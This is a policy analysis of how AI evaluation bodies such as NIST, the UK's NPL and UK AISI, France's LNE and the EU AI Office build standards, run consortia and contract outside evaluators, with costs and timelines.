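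An older NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests how AI systems perform with people in realistic conditions, where a good benchmark score may mean little. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, each a language model that people could talk to in text. NIST combined judgements by trained experts with feedback from the people who tried the applications, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. It arranged the results in a "measurement tree", which lets readers trace an overall score down to the details behind it. NIST (2025) thought the technique held great promise, but seven applications are too few to show that the scores predict real problems. The pilot was also slow, with the report appearing in November 2025,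 18 months after the evaluation plan of May 2024.

### The British and French institutes

The UK government has hired its standards institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), to develop methods of this kind. The contract for NPL's Centre for AI Measurement runs from April 1, 2026, to March 31, 2030, and is worth £10.5 million before tax, or about £2.6 million a year. The work described in the contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), includes research on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems. NPL must also help companies develop products for AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as they should) and share what it learns.

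The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave NPL the contract without a competition, on the grounds that technical reasons ruled out other suppliers and there was no reasonable alternative. It published its intention to do so on January 7, 2026, two weeks before it signed. The justification is strong for measurement science, since the country has only one national metrology institute, but weaker for tests of highly capable models. NPL describes its past AI work as mostly collaborative projects on particular applications, such as heart monitoring and breast-cancer screening, and the government's experience of testing frontier models is in UK AISI.

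NPL's performance targets are modest. It must produce at least three research outputs a year, and at least three collaborative research projects or industry events in total. At the minimum of 12 outputs, the contract would cost £875,000 per output, although the money also pays for the other work. The targets measure activity, so NPL could meet them even if no evaluator used its methods. The number of evaluators who adopted a method would be a better target, though harder for NPL to control.

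NPL set the official launch for November 10, 2026, seven months into the contract. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* listed talks on turning general frameworks into measurement protocols, and a deputy director of UK AISI was due to join a panel on the science behind AI assurance. That contact is a start, but the centre will need to work much more closely with UK AISI if its methods are to suit the models that UK AISI tests. The government's keynote speaker was from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which by then handled policy on AI adoption.

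LNE, France's institute, has more practice in testing. The evaluations it had counted by February 2025 average about 100 a year, while NIST planned four rapid-testing reports on frontier models for 2027. The two figures measure different things, since one of LNE's evaluations could be a small test of a speech or image system. But running about 100 tests a year gives an institute many chances to find out which of its procedures fail.

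The two European institutes also see their role differently. Britain's NPL thinks that continuing checks on whether AI products meet requirements are probably a job for regulators or specialist organisations. This leaves more room for private firms, which is part of what the government is paying for, since NPL presents the centre as a way to get assurance tools to market faster. France's LNE offers services and facilities to companies facing the EU's AI Act, which keeps the people who write methods close to the people who use them.

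### Whether standards are too slow

The usual objection to this work is that AI changes faster than standards institutes can write guidance. NPL partly agrees, accepting that the thoroughness of metrology can make rapid development difficult and that metrology institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies. Model release dates also support the objection. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, according to NIST, 59 days after GLM-5.2, which is less time than the public had to comment on AI 800-2.

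Evaluators do not have to wait for the final text of AI 800-2. The International Network built its July guide on the draft, and an evaluation body can name a dated draft in a contract. Drafts work less well for regulators, who need a text that will not change. As the International Network points out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show that their results are valid and reproducible. Regulators therefore already need a fixed text, because someone has to decide what counts as showing this.

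Standards last longer when they cover procedures rather than individual tests. Tests age quickly because models learn the questions or become good enough to answer nearly all of them. Holding back some tasks for the final score, for example, was good advice in 2023 and still is. The durability of procedures is probably the best defence of the institutes, and it supports NIST's decision to put specific methods in an appendix.

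But this defence justifies only part of the delay. Uplift studies consist mostly of procedure, and governments have worried since 2023 about models that help people make weapons. NIST published its draft on these studies three years later and cannot finalise it before the end of February 2027. In the meantime, evaluation bodies have had to choose their own comparisons or rely on outside guidance, such as that from the research organisation RAND. The zero drafts might speed up formal standards, but two outlines are little evidence that they will.

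Moving faster also risks spreading a flawed method. If NIST had standardized an uplift method in 2024, evaluators might now be repeating its mistakes in every study. It is also hard to say how much a good standard would help, because few people have tried to measure the effects of AI standards. A January 2026 NIST report only outlines a possible way to find out whether a standard promotes innovation, reduces harm and increases public trust. For now, an evaluation body would do best to follow the published drafts on procedure and spend its own money on new, private test questions.

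## Setting up and running a consortium

Evaluators are more likely to follow a published method if they helped to write it. In a consortium, companies, universities and outside evaluators work on the same text under common terms, so they have to settle their disagreements. They wouldn't have to if they only sent a standards institute comments on a draft, as people did with NIST's AI 800-2. The best-documented case in AI evaluation is the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed in May 2026. It has brought together more than 280 organisations and published very little. NIST expected its work to resume in August 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that it had.

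### Joining

An organisation applies by sending a letter of interest. NIST asks what role the organisation would play, what expertise it has, and which products, data or services it would use. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. Applicants should leave out trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in the letter as proprietary. NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. This method is quick and protects NIST from accusations of favouritism, but it could fill the consortium with governance consultants and still leave a group without a chemist.

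The first round drew over 600 letters in 75 days, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. About 200 organisations had joined when the consortium launched in February 2024, and more than 290 by that December, so fewer than half of the applicants became members. NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025 but did not reopen them until May 29, 2026, more than two years after the first deadline. NIST (2026) announced in the Federal Register that it now accepts letters at any time and will probably review them twice a year. An organisation that applies just after a review could therefore wait about six months for the next one.

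NIST then screens the applicant through internal procedures. Its *AI Consortium FAQs* mentions these procedures but does not give the criteria. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals cannot. In October 2026, the members included the University of Genoa and LatticeFlow, a Swiss company.

An applicant that passes signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US agreement under which a federal laboratory and a partner pool their work without the laboratory paying the partner. The consortium uses the same template for every member's CRADA, whereas a CRADA with a single evaluator can be written around one project. Some organisations, such as certain government bodies, cannot legally sign a CRADA, but NIST can admit them under a separate agreement.

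The agreement has to name everyone who will take part, including people who help informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. A new person can't start until NIST returns a signed amendment with their name in it. In July 2026 NIST was also postponing such additions until it had finished amending all the existing agreements. The paperwork could easily take longer than the work if, for example, a group working on chemical risks needed a member's toxicologist for one afternoon.

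The last step is joining a task group, where members do the technical work. NIST makes the final decisions about the groups, so a member can offer its expertise but cannot choose where NIST uses it.

### The 2023 agreement

The original agreement charged each member $1,000 a year. It gave members no NIST money, because US law on CRADAs lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to outside partners but not funds. With 280 members, the fee would raise $280,000 a year, less than the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress estimates one employee at the US center costs. The fee is a small part of what an active member spends. Lending one specialist for a day a month costs about $19,000 a year, assuming the same $350,000 annual cost per employee.

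Giving NIST final authority over the groups makes sense for a consortium of this size, because competing developers in a group might never agree unanimously on how to test their products, and someone has to decide. But this makes the work depend on NIST's priorities and staff. If a new administration changes those priorities, or the official who runs a group leaves, the members can't simply continue under the consortium's name.

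Members also had to hold back results until the consortium published them jointly, after a 30-day review. This makes it safer for a company to share an unpublished finding, because other members cannot announce it on their own. The rule works poorly for urgent results, since the review alone would use up the 30 days of early access that the government can get under the June 2026 executive order. It also makes the consortium hard to judge from outside, because a group that has done nothing cannot be distinguished from one with a finished but unpublished study.

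Inventions from the joint work go into the public domain. This is mostly an advantage for testing methods, because evaluators can follow a standard without needing a licence. But a firm that makes its money from its own method of testing agents has good reason to develop that method outside the consortium and contribute only what it is willing to give away.

The last important clause excluded any testing of models with national security implications. This ruled out much of what governments most want to know, including whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon. Members could discuss how to design such a test, but the US center ran the tests itself under separate agreements with developers. NIST probably had little choice with hundreds of members, but the exclusion meant the consortium could not supply the center's most sensitive evaluations.

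### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The first changes came soon after President Trump took office in 2025. A new version of the agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report. The new version also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and labelling AI-generated material.

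NIST renamed the consortium and widened its scope in the notice of May 29, 2026. Under the founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the consortium was to promote "safe and trustworthy AI", especially in the most advanced systems. Its purpose is now to promote the development and use of AI in general. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists 13 focus areas, including agriculture, energy, forensic science and high-security data centres. The list also includes authenticating digital content, so part of the work dropped in 2025 seems to have returned.

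NIST also changed the skills it asks for. The 2023 notice listed 17, and the page for applicants listed 11 in October 2026. Besides the three terms dropped in 2025, NIST had removed trustworthy AI, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), the study of how people and AI work together, and methods that combine social and technical research. It had added only security vulnerabilities. Some of this may be relabelling, since a red-teamer could apply as an expert in security vulnerabilities, but a fairness specialist would find it harder to choose a suitable heading.

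The 2026 notice provides for national security research in separate groups, which partly fills the gap in the 2023 agreement. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone decides who takes part, and members of these groups have to meet extra requirements for risk management and research security. NIST planned to settle the rules for classified work after the relaunch. Separate groups seem a better design than a single consortium for everything, because they let NIST choose a few suitable members for sensitive work. However, a chemical company that joins the consortium can't assume it will be admitted to the group where its knowledge would matter most.

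Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Among other things, the amendment restricts what they can say in public. A member may use one fixed statement, which describes the collaboration and adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. It may also repost NIST's announcements. It should make no other public statement about the consortium, and it has to send NIST any draft opinion article for clearance.

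Without the restriction, a company could imply that NIST had approved its product. But the restriction also covers a member who wants to tell the public that a group has not met for six months. Other changes also suggest a move away from openness. The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The page for new applicants uses nearly the same sentence without those words, and NIST now offers the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

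It is unclear whether NIST kept the $1,000 fee. PolicyRisk describes the consortium as having "no cost to join", which could mean that NIST dropped the fee or only that applying is free.

### The six task groups

NIST divided the relaunched consortium's work among six groups. The first two columns of the table follow NIST's descriptions, and the last gives a reasonable test of whether each group has finished.

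| Task group | What it has to deliver | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | A preliminary standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | A standards organisation receives the draft |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts in NIST's ARIA programme | ARIA uses the toolkit in a round of tests |
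| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A list of gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science, in order of priority | NIST publishes the list |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Possible solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | No fixed product |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | NIST publishes the templates and developers use them |
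| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on new ways of measuring and evaluating AI in this field | No fixed product |

At least three of the groups support work that NIST had already begun. By March 2026, NIST had outlines for zero drafts on testing and on documentation, and had finished the ARIA pilot. BENGAL works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Attaching groups to existing projects is sensible because someone at NIST already needs the result, but it will also make the members' contributions difficult to identify. For example, if the testing draft reaches a standards organisation in 2027, NIST staff may have written nearly all of it.

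The groups cover only some of the focus areas. One covers chemical and biological risks and another covers evaluation methods, but none is mainly about what models can do in cyber operations, one of the US center's main subjects. No group's stated task is uplift studies. The chemical and biological group would be the natural one to settle what "without the model" should mean in such a study, and NIST will be revising its draft guideline on uplift in 2027. But a group that only has to share insights could easily fail to settle this in time for the revision.

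### What the consortium has produced

The best public record of the early work is NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, from December 2024. By then the consortium had worked for ten months on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, AI-generated content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Members presented findings on a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage risks. Others spoke about how to evaluate whether models help with chemical or biological misuse, and about safeguards against deliberate misuse of models.

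These are plausible results for a first year, and the chemical and biological work covered the right questions: what models can do, who might misuse them and how, and how to test for it. But NIST's announcement lists only the headings, so an evaluator who wasn't at the meeting couldn't use the results.

Very little public activity followed the consortium's launch. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the relaunch as the first news of the group in some time. The article also said it was unclear what the consortium had been doing since it was set up, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, given the December 2024 announcement, but the consortium appears to have published no full research report of its own in the 27 months between its launch and relaunch. Members may have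 shaped NIST documents that do not credit them, but there is no way to check how much.

At the end of July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had stopped or slowed down. NIST updated its member list and applicant page on October 20, so the administrative side was active. It does not seem to have announced a meeting, a draft or any other result from the six groups since the relaunch. The groups may have been working privately since August, as the agreement allows, but it is too early to plan an evaluation around their output.

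The membership also seems to have shrunk. NIST cited 280 or more members in May, but its October 20 list has 190 entries, three of which appear to repeat a university under another name. Turnover was higher than these totals suggest. The launch list (NIST, 2024) included 22 organisations with names beginning with A. Only seven were still listed in October 2026, and those missing included Accenture, the chipmaker AMD and the Allen Institute for AI. One letter is a small sample, and some organisations may have changed their names.

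NIST gives no reason for the drop. The amendment is the most likely cause, since a member that hasn't signed it may not appear on the list. Some organisations probably objected to the new purpose or the limits on public statements, and others may have been waiting for their lawyers. Many may have decided that the consortium wasn't worth more paperwork.

The remaining members are still a useful group. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers are among the people who write the tests. Of the four specialised evaluators that *Frontier AI Auditing* picks out, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are members, but SecureBio is not. Other members include banks, hospitals, arms manufacturers, the farm-machinery company Deere and the New York Public Library. The only federal agency on the list is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

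The US center's role in the consortium has become less clear. The consortium began as part of the US AI Safety Institute, but when NIST announced the relaunch, it described the consortium as a project of NIST as a whole and did not mention the center. If the center has no special say over the agenda, it may have to compete with work on agriculture and forensic science for the members' attention.

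### The British and South Korean consortia

The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, launched in June 2026, is much smaller and has a different purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology convened it, and BCS, the professional body for IT workers, leads it. The founding members are six organisations and two independent experts, and UK AISI is not among them. The organisations include BCS, NPL, the British Standards Institute, the national accreditation service and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

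These members are laying the foundations of a profession for people who check AI systems, rather than testing models themselves. They will start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and will also map what information those people need from the companies they check. The code and framework could eventually support a certification scheme, probably beginning with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The map of information needs is likely to be the most useful product for UK AISI, since an outside evaluator who can't see a system's logs or settings may be unable to explain its score.

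The decisions appear to rest with the small core group. Companies advise it through a separate industry group led by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. This keeps developers further from the decisions than the NIST consortium does, although BCS certifies IT professionals itself and could gain from a new certificate. The consortium has an initial term of one year, so it will be clear by the middle of 2027 whether it has delivered. Eight members can probably agree on a code of ethics in that time. It is less certain that thousands of practitioners will follow a code they had little part in writing, and NIST's broad membership would be an advantage there.

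South Korea's consortium is closer to NIST's in purpose. Twenty-four companies, universities and research organisations signed a memorandum of understanding with the country's AI Safety Institute when it opened in November 2024, agreeing to work with it on research, policy and evaluation. The signatories included Naver, Samsung Electronics and the science university KAIST. The institute appears to set the direction. With 24 members, it can know what each one is good at, which is hard for NIST with 190. But such a memorandum usually records intentions rather than enforceable duties, so the institute probably has no more power than NIST to make a member do the work.

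### When a consortium is worth the trouble

A consortium is most useful for work that has value only if many organisations adopt it, such as documentation templates. A developer that has spent six months negotiating a template knows what each field means and has probably removed the ones it could never fill in. The same applies to common definitions, such as whether a model passes a task if it succeeds once in five attempts.

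Public comment is a fairly good alternative to a consortium. NIST drafted AI 800-2 during its consortium's quiet period and collected public comments on it, all without membership agreements. A consortium is worth running only if it provides something more, most likely private data that members will share only under an agreement, or experts who will keep working on a problem after the comment period ends. NIST has not shown publicly that its consortium has provided either.

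Test questions are harder to keep secret as a consortium adds members. Suppose 190 members each name three people, and each of those 570 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking a test question in a given year. If all of them can see the questions, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.999^{570}$, or 43%. For a team of ten it is 1%. Real leaks are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but the difference is large enough that a consortium should not write or hold private test questions. The separate security groups make sense for the same reason.

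Consortium members could contribute a lot of work, but nobody can count on it. If each of the 190 members supplied one person for one day a month, they would provide the equivalent of about ten full-time employees. The US center's $10 million a year pays for about 22 employees after overheads, contracts and computing. If only one member in five supplied someone, the total would be about two, and NIST's own staff might spend more time than that on agreements, meetings and screening. NIST expects members to contribute, but neither the 2023 notice nor the 2026 page for applicants sets a minimum number of hours.

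Free riding is therefore the obvious danger, because once NIST publishes a template, a company that did nothing can use it as freely as one that spent $19,000 of staff time on it. The main benefit to a company of doing the work is influence over the text, so the most active members will tend to be those with the most at stake in what it requires. Outsiders can't measure how much each member contributes, because NIST doesn't publish attendance figures or show which members wrote what.

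Idle groups are a little easier to spot. Members presented the chemical and biological group's work in December 2024, and by May 2026 NIST was "restarting" the group, so it must have stopped in between. NIST has not explained why. A change of government, a change in the center's mandate and the loss of key staff are all plausible reasons, and a larger membership would not have helped with any of them.

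Membership can also become a form of publicity. After the launch, NIST hosted a page of members' statements, *AISIC Member Perspectives*, including one from Adobe, which said it was "honored" to join. For $1,000 a year, a company could show that it was working with the government on AI safety, even if it never sent anyone to a meeting. The fixed statement in the 2026 amendment makes membership less useful as publicity, though a logo on NIST's list still has some value. Publishing the names of the organisations that worked on each document would probably help more, because it would credit the members who contributed and make it easy to see which did not.

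An evaluation body with fewer staff than NIST would do better to copy the small size and fixed deadline of the British group than the large membership of the American one. It could invite perhaps ten organisations to write one document in a year, publish the draft for others to criticise, and then close the group unless it had another document to write. For the hypothetical test of 100 programs, the group could agree on what counts as a pass and which tools the model gets. The programs must stay secret and be ready by a fixed date, so the body should pay a few people to write them.

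## Paying outside evaluators to build and run tests

An evaluation body that needs a private test can pay for one through an open competition, an order from a list of approved suppliers (a "call-off"), a contract given directly to one supplier, a grant or a prize. It can also sign an unpaid agreement with someone who already has a suitable test. For most new tests, a call-off seems best because it is much quicker than an open competition and still lets the body compare bids. Most of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) buys on behalf of UK AISI and publishes notices of its contracts.

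### Comparing the methods

The times in the table run from the bid deadline to the start of work, or to contract signing for the open competition.

| Method | Who pays | Who owns a new test | Who decides on publication | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | The body | Usually the body | Usually the body | 150 days in one case |
| Call-off | The body | The body, under the UK terms | Usually the body | 12 and 31 days in two cases |
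| Direct award | The body | Usually the body | Usually the body | 35 days in one case |
| Grant | The body or another funder | Usually the recipient | Usually the recipient | Varies, often months |
| Prize | The body, for successful entries only | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
| Unpaid agreement | Each side covers its own costs | Usually whoever brought it | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the negotiation |

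DSIT announced the open competition for chemistry and biology tests on August 13, 2024, in *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), and gave bidders a month. It signed the contract on February 10, 2025, six months after the announcement. Call-offs are quicker partly because suppliers on the list have already accepted standard terms. These times exclude the weeks staff spend writing a specification, which both routes require.

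A direct award is not always faster than a call-off. DSIT hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, to test models that use biology tools, and work began five weeks after the listed closing date (DSIT, 2024). DSIT can move faster in an emergency. In June 2026, it issued an award notice for Avella Security, which was already supporting UK AISI's work, six days after its first notice (DSIT, 2026).

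Under the standard terms of RM6200, the British government's list of AI suppliers, the buyer owns anything new that the supplier creates. The supplier keeps what it already owned but gives the buyer a permanent licence to use and change it. An evaluator can therefore adapt an existing test for the government and go on selling the original. *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), an order from another public body, the Crown Prosecution Service, reproduces the standard terms.

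Grants usually leave the recipient free to publish, so they suit research on methods better than writing secret test questions. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers around the world who work on gaps in its priority areas, according to DSIT's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*. The fund was slow to start, since DSIT (2025) published the call on March 5, 2025, and set the deadline for August 1.

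An evaluation body can also use a test that someone else funded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by AI developers, funded the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must give practical advice on laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio built the test, which has 322 questions, some with photographs. Regulators, academic researchers and developers' safety teams can use it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. But because developers can see the test, it is a poor choice for a government that wants to evaluate models on questions their developers have not seen.

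Prizes work best when success is easy to check, for example when someone finds a way past a model's safeguards. A body could also offer £1,000 for each accidental shortcut found in the hypothetical test of 100 programs. If entrants found 20, it would pay £20,000 and could then fix them. But every entrant would have to see the programs, so the body would need to restrict entry to a few people it trusted or offer the prize only for practice programs.

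### What UK AISI has bought

These eight contracts are worth about £9.6 million in total. They are not everything UK AISI has bought, but they show the range.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Awarded | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology tests for models that use tools | £235,084 | January 2024 | Direct award |
| Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | July 2024 | 4 |
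| Smarter Society | Administering a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | October 2024 | Not stated |
| Faculty | Descriptions of likely attacks on safeguards | £298,630 | November 2024 | Not stated |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests, expert baselines and grading | £950,000 | February 2025 | 3 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5,000,000 | July 2025 | 18 |
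| SaferAI | Review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | 1 (direct award) |
| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring AI risks in infrastructure | £348,959 | December 2025 | Not stated |

More than half the money went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. DSIT announced the award in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). It scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on wider social benefits. The contract is worth £5 million, twice DSIT's first estimate, and DSIT did not explain the increase. It described the work only as "high quality research and evaluations". A broad contract like this lets UK AISI change its questions as models change, without a new competition each time, but it also prevents outsiders from working out what a test costs or whether £5 million was a good price.

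The evaluation fund was an attempt to buy many tests at once. According to DSIT (2025), UK AISI needed outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Smarter Society, a small British company, won the £2.3 million contract to administer the fund. That sum probably includes money for the tests, since it would be a very high fee for administration alone. The contract ran for only 161 days, from October 21, 2024, to the end of the government's financial year on March 31. That is about £14,000 a day, a pace that leaves little time to reject weak tests.

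Using an administrator makes sense if UK AISI's researchers would otherwise have to negotiate dozens of small contracts. UK AISI had the same problem in mind when it looked for a company to help it find and contract evaluators, as DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner* describes. But UK AISI's own specialists still have to check the work they receive. The public also learned about the fund late because DSIT published the award almost a year after making it.

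Biology work attracted fewer bidders than cyber work. DSIT received four bids for the benchmarks it ordered in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and three for the larger contract that followed, *AISI ChemBio* (2025). The consultancy Deloitte won both. Under the larger contract, Deloitte writes questions and grading guides, finds experts to attempt the questions, and has experts grade the models' answers. UK AISI gives detailed guidance for each item.

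The same contract supports uplift studies, and DSIT expected Deloitte to subcontract about 9% of its value, or £85,500, for wet-lab work. The earlier comparison with a web search needs 270 people, which would leave £317 per person for recruitment, supervision, materials and laboratory time. The money would pay only for a pilot or a contribution to someone else's study.

Smaller contracts have gone to specialists. Faculty, a London AI company, improved UK AISI's descriptions of how attackers might get around a model's safeguards, under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). SaferAI, a French organisation, reviewed UK AISI's own risk assessment methods. DSIT awarded SaferAI's contract without competition, and its only explanation, in *Justification* (2025), was "absence of competition for technical reason". That is hard to accept without more detail, because several research groups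 study AI risk assessment. Still, the contract was worth £63,543, a modest price for an outside opinion on methods that underlie the rest of UK AISI's work.

In January 2025 DSIT proposed a dedicated supplier list for this kind of work, worth £19.5 million over three years. *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) covered biology, cyber misuse, persuasion, autonomous systems and the supply of survey participants. DSIT planned to open the competition around May 2025, but in December it was still ordering from the general list. The general list's categories do not always fit the work. When DSIT had to choose categories for its study of AI in infrastructure, one of those it chose was "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots".

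### Unpaid agreements in the United States

The US center relies more on agreements under which it does not pay the evaluator. By March 2026 it had CRADAs or DTAs (presumably data transfer agreements) with METR, SecureBio, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois, the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for models. NIST listed three benefits: access to private benchmarks, access to companies' own data on how AI is spreading, and the ability to share benchmarks the center has improved.

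These agreements are a sensible choice for a center with so little money for contracts. The center may need only staff time to run a private benchmark that took an evaluator a year to build. In exchange, the government uses the evaluator's test, and the evaluator may get back a better version. Sharing improved versions also saves other evaluators from having to find the same mistakes again.

The center can't easily use an unpaid agreement to get a test that nobody wants to build. METR will keep working on tests of autonomous agents because that is its main subject, but it has no reason to spend six months on a narrow question from one ministry. An unpaid agreement also leaves the center with no payment to withhold if the work is late. The center therefore has to pay for some work. SecureBio has one of the unpaid agreements and also has what it calls a "Bio R&D contract" with the center. Using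 unpaid agreements for existing tests and contracts for new ones seems a good division, but one firm is not enough to show that the center follows it as a policy.

### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU AI Office has bought three years of help in one large competition. It asked for bids by August 25, 2025, as reported in BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The tender had six parts, or lots, with these values according to SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*:

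- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €1.8 million
- cyberattacks, €2 million
- loss of control over AI systems, €1.8 million
- harmful manipulation of people, €1.2 million
- wider social risks, such as discrimination, €1.2 million
- software for testing AI agents, €1.08 million

For each of the five risks, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They then build tests that only the Commission can use, add suitable public tests, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* also provides for red-teaming and uplift studies on demand, and regular briefings on new models and incidents. Starting with how harm could happen is a good idea because it gives the AI Office a way to reject tests that are difficult but irrelevant.

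FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the first lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI announced the award in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It is also a subcontractor for the work on manipulation. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on social risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. That project began with a meeting in January, four to five months after the bid deadline, and runs to the end of 2028. It is less clear who leads the other four lots.

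SamuelK, who worked for a company that helps bidders, complained in July 2025 that AI tenders kept going to standard consultancies that were good at paperwork but knew little about the subject. The two known results only partly fit that complaint. The first lot went to specialists, and Technopolis, though a policy consultancy, had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. SamuelK also advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to team up, and small organisations did have to do so.

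The budget is small for the amount of work. The first lot is €600,000 a year, or €100,000 for each of the six organisations if they share it equally. At the Institute for Progress's rate, that would pay for about a third of an employee. The British contract with Deloitte is worth nearly twice as much per year and covers only chemistry and biology. The EU contractors can save money by reusing existing tests. SecureBio will supply some, including the Virology Capabilities Test, along with new ones to fill gaps in coverage (SecureBio, 2026). A large uplift study would probably need extra money.

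### One commission from specification to handover

DSIT published the full specification for its contract with RAND Europe in *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), which makes the contract a useful example. The contract pays for a way to monitor risks rather than a test of a model, so other contracts are better guides to hidden questions and human baselines.

DSIT wanted to know where the operators of critical infrastructure use AI and what could go wrong. It let bidders propose a method, but the winner had to combine statistics with other evidence, involve regulators in the design, avoid duplicating existing guidance and finish in six months. The budget was capped at £350,000, and RAND Europe won with a price of £348,959, according to DSIT (2026). Deloitte's price of £950,000 matched DSIT's published estimate exactly. Bidders who know the budget compete on how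 much they offer for it, which is reasonable for research but reveals little about what the work costs.

RAND Europe had to deliver five things in 2026:

1. a project schedule and a list of risks to the project, by January 30
2. a map of AI use and risks across all infrastructure, by February 9
3. draft monitoring methods for energy and water, by March 30
4. a draft method for all sectors, with indicators and ways to collect the data, by May 25
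5. a tested final method, with guidance and a plan for a pilot, by June 29

Starting with energy and water was sensible, because RAND could fix mistakes in those drafts before writing the general version. But the general draft came only five weeks before the final one, which left very little time for regulators to try it and for RAND to correct it. DSIT named the tight schedule as a key risk.

A body buying the 100-program test could pilot it even earlier by paying for ten programs before ordering the rest. If a fifth of the contractor's programs had shortcuts, the chance of finding at least one among the ten would be $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, assuming the engineers who checked them missed nothing. The contractor could then change how it built the other 90.

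The order should also state who may see the finished programs. The EU's requirement that new tests stay private to the Commission is a good model, but the contractor's staff will still have seen the tests they wrote. The body can reduce the risk of leaks by splitting the work between two contractors, having them delete their copies after delivery, and choosing itself which programs to use for the final score. DSIT's proposed supplier list would have required bidders to meet a basic government cybersecurity standard, which seems to be the minimum a body should require.

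The next item is the human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. Without it, a score is easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. A minister who didn't know that would think a model's score of 40% was weak, although it is almost twice the experts' average. Baselines are expensive. If three engineers each spent two hours on every one of the 100 programs, at £100 an hour, the baseline would cost £60,000. Using a random 30 of the programs would cut that to £18,000.

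RAND Europe had to arrange an independent review of everything it delivered, for example by an outside academic. It also had to give DSIT all the data behind its results so that DSIT could run its own checks. DSIT's project manager, its research lead and the senior official responsible for the money sign off the final work. RAND chooses its own reviewer, which is the weak point. An evaluation body buying a test should choose the reviewer itself, because a reviewer friendly to the contractor could easily miss shortcuts.

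DSIT owns the results and decides whether to publish them. RAND Europe had to prepare one version for publication and another that kept the sensitive parts. It also had to write an exit plan within the first month, in no more than two pages. Planning the handover early is worthwhile because a supplier has less reason to help once it has been paid. For a test, the handover should include the code, the grading guide, the baseline data and a list of known faults. An engineer from the evaluation body should run the whole test once without help before anyone signs off on the handover.

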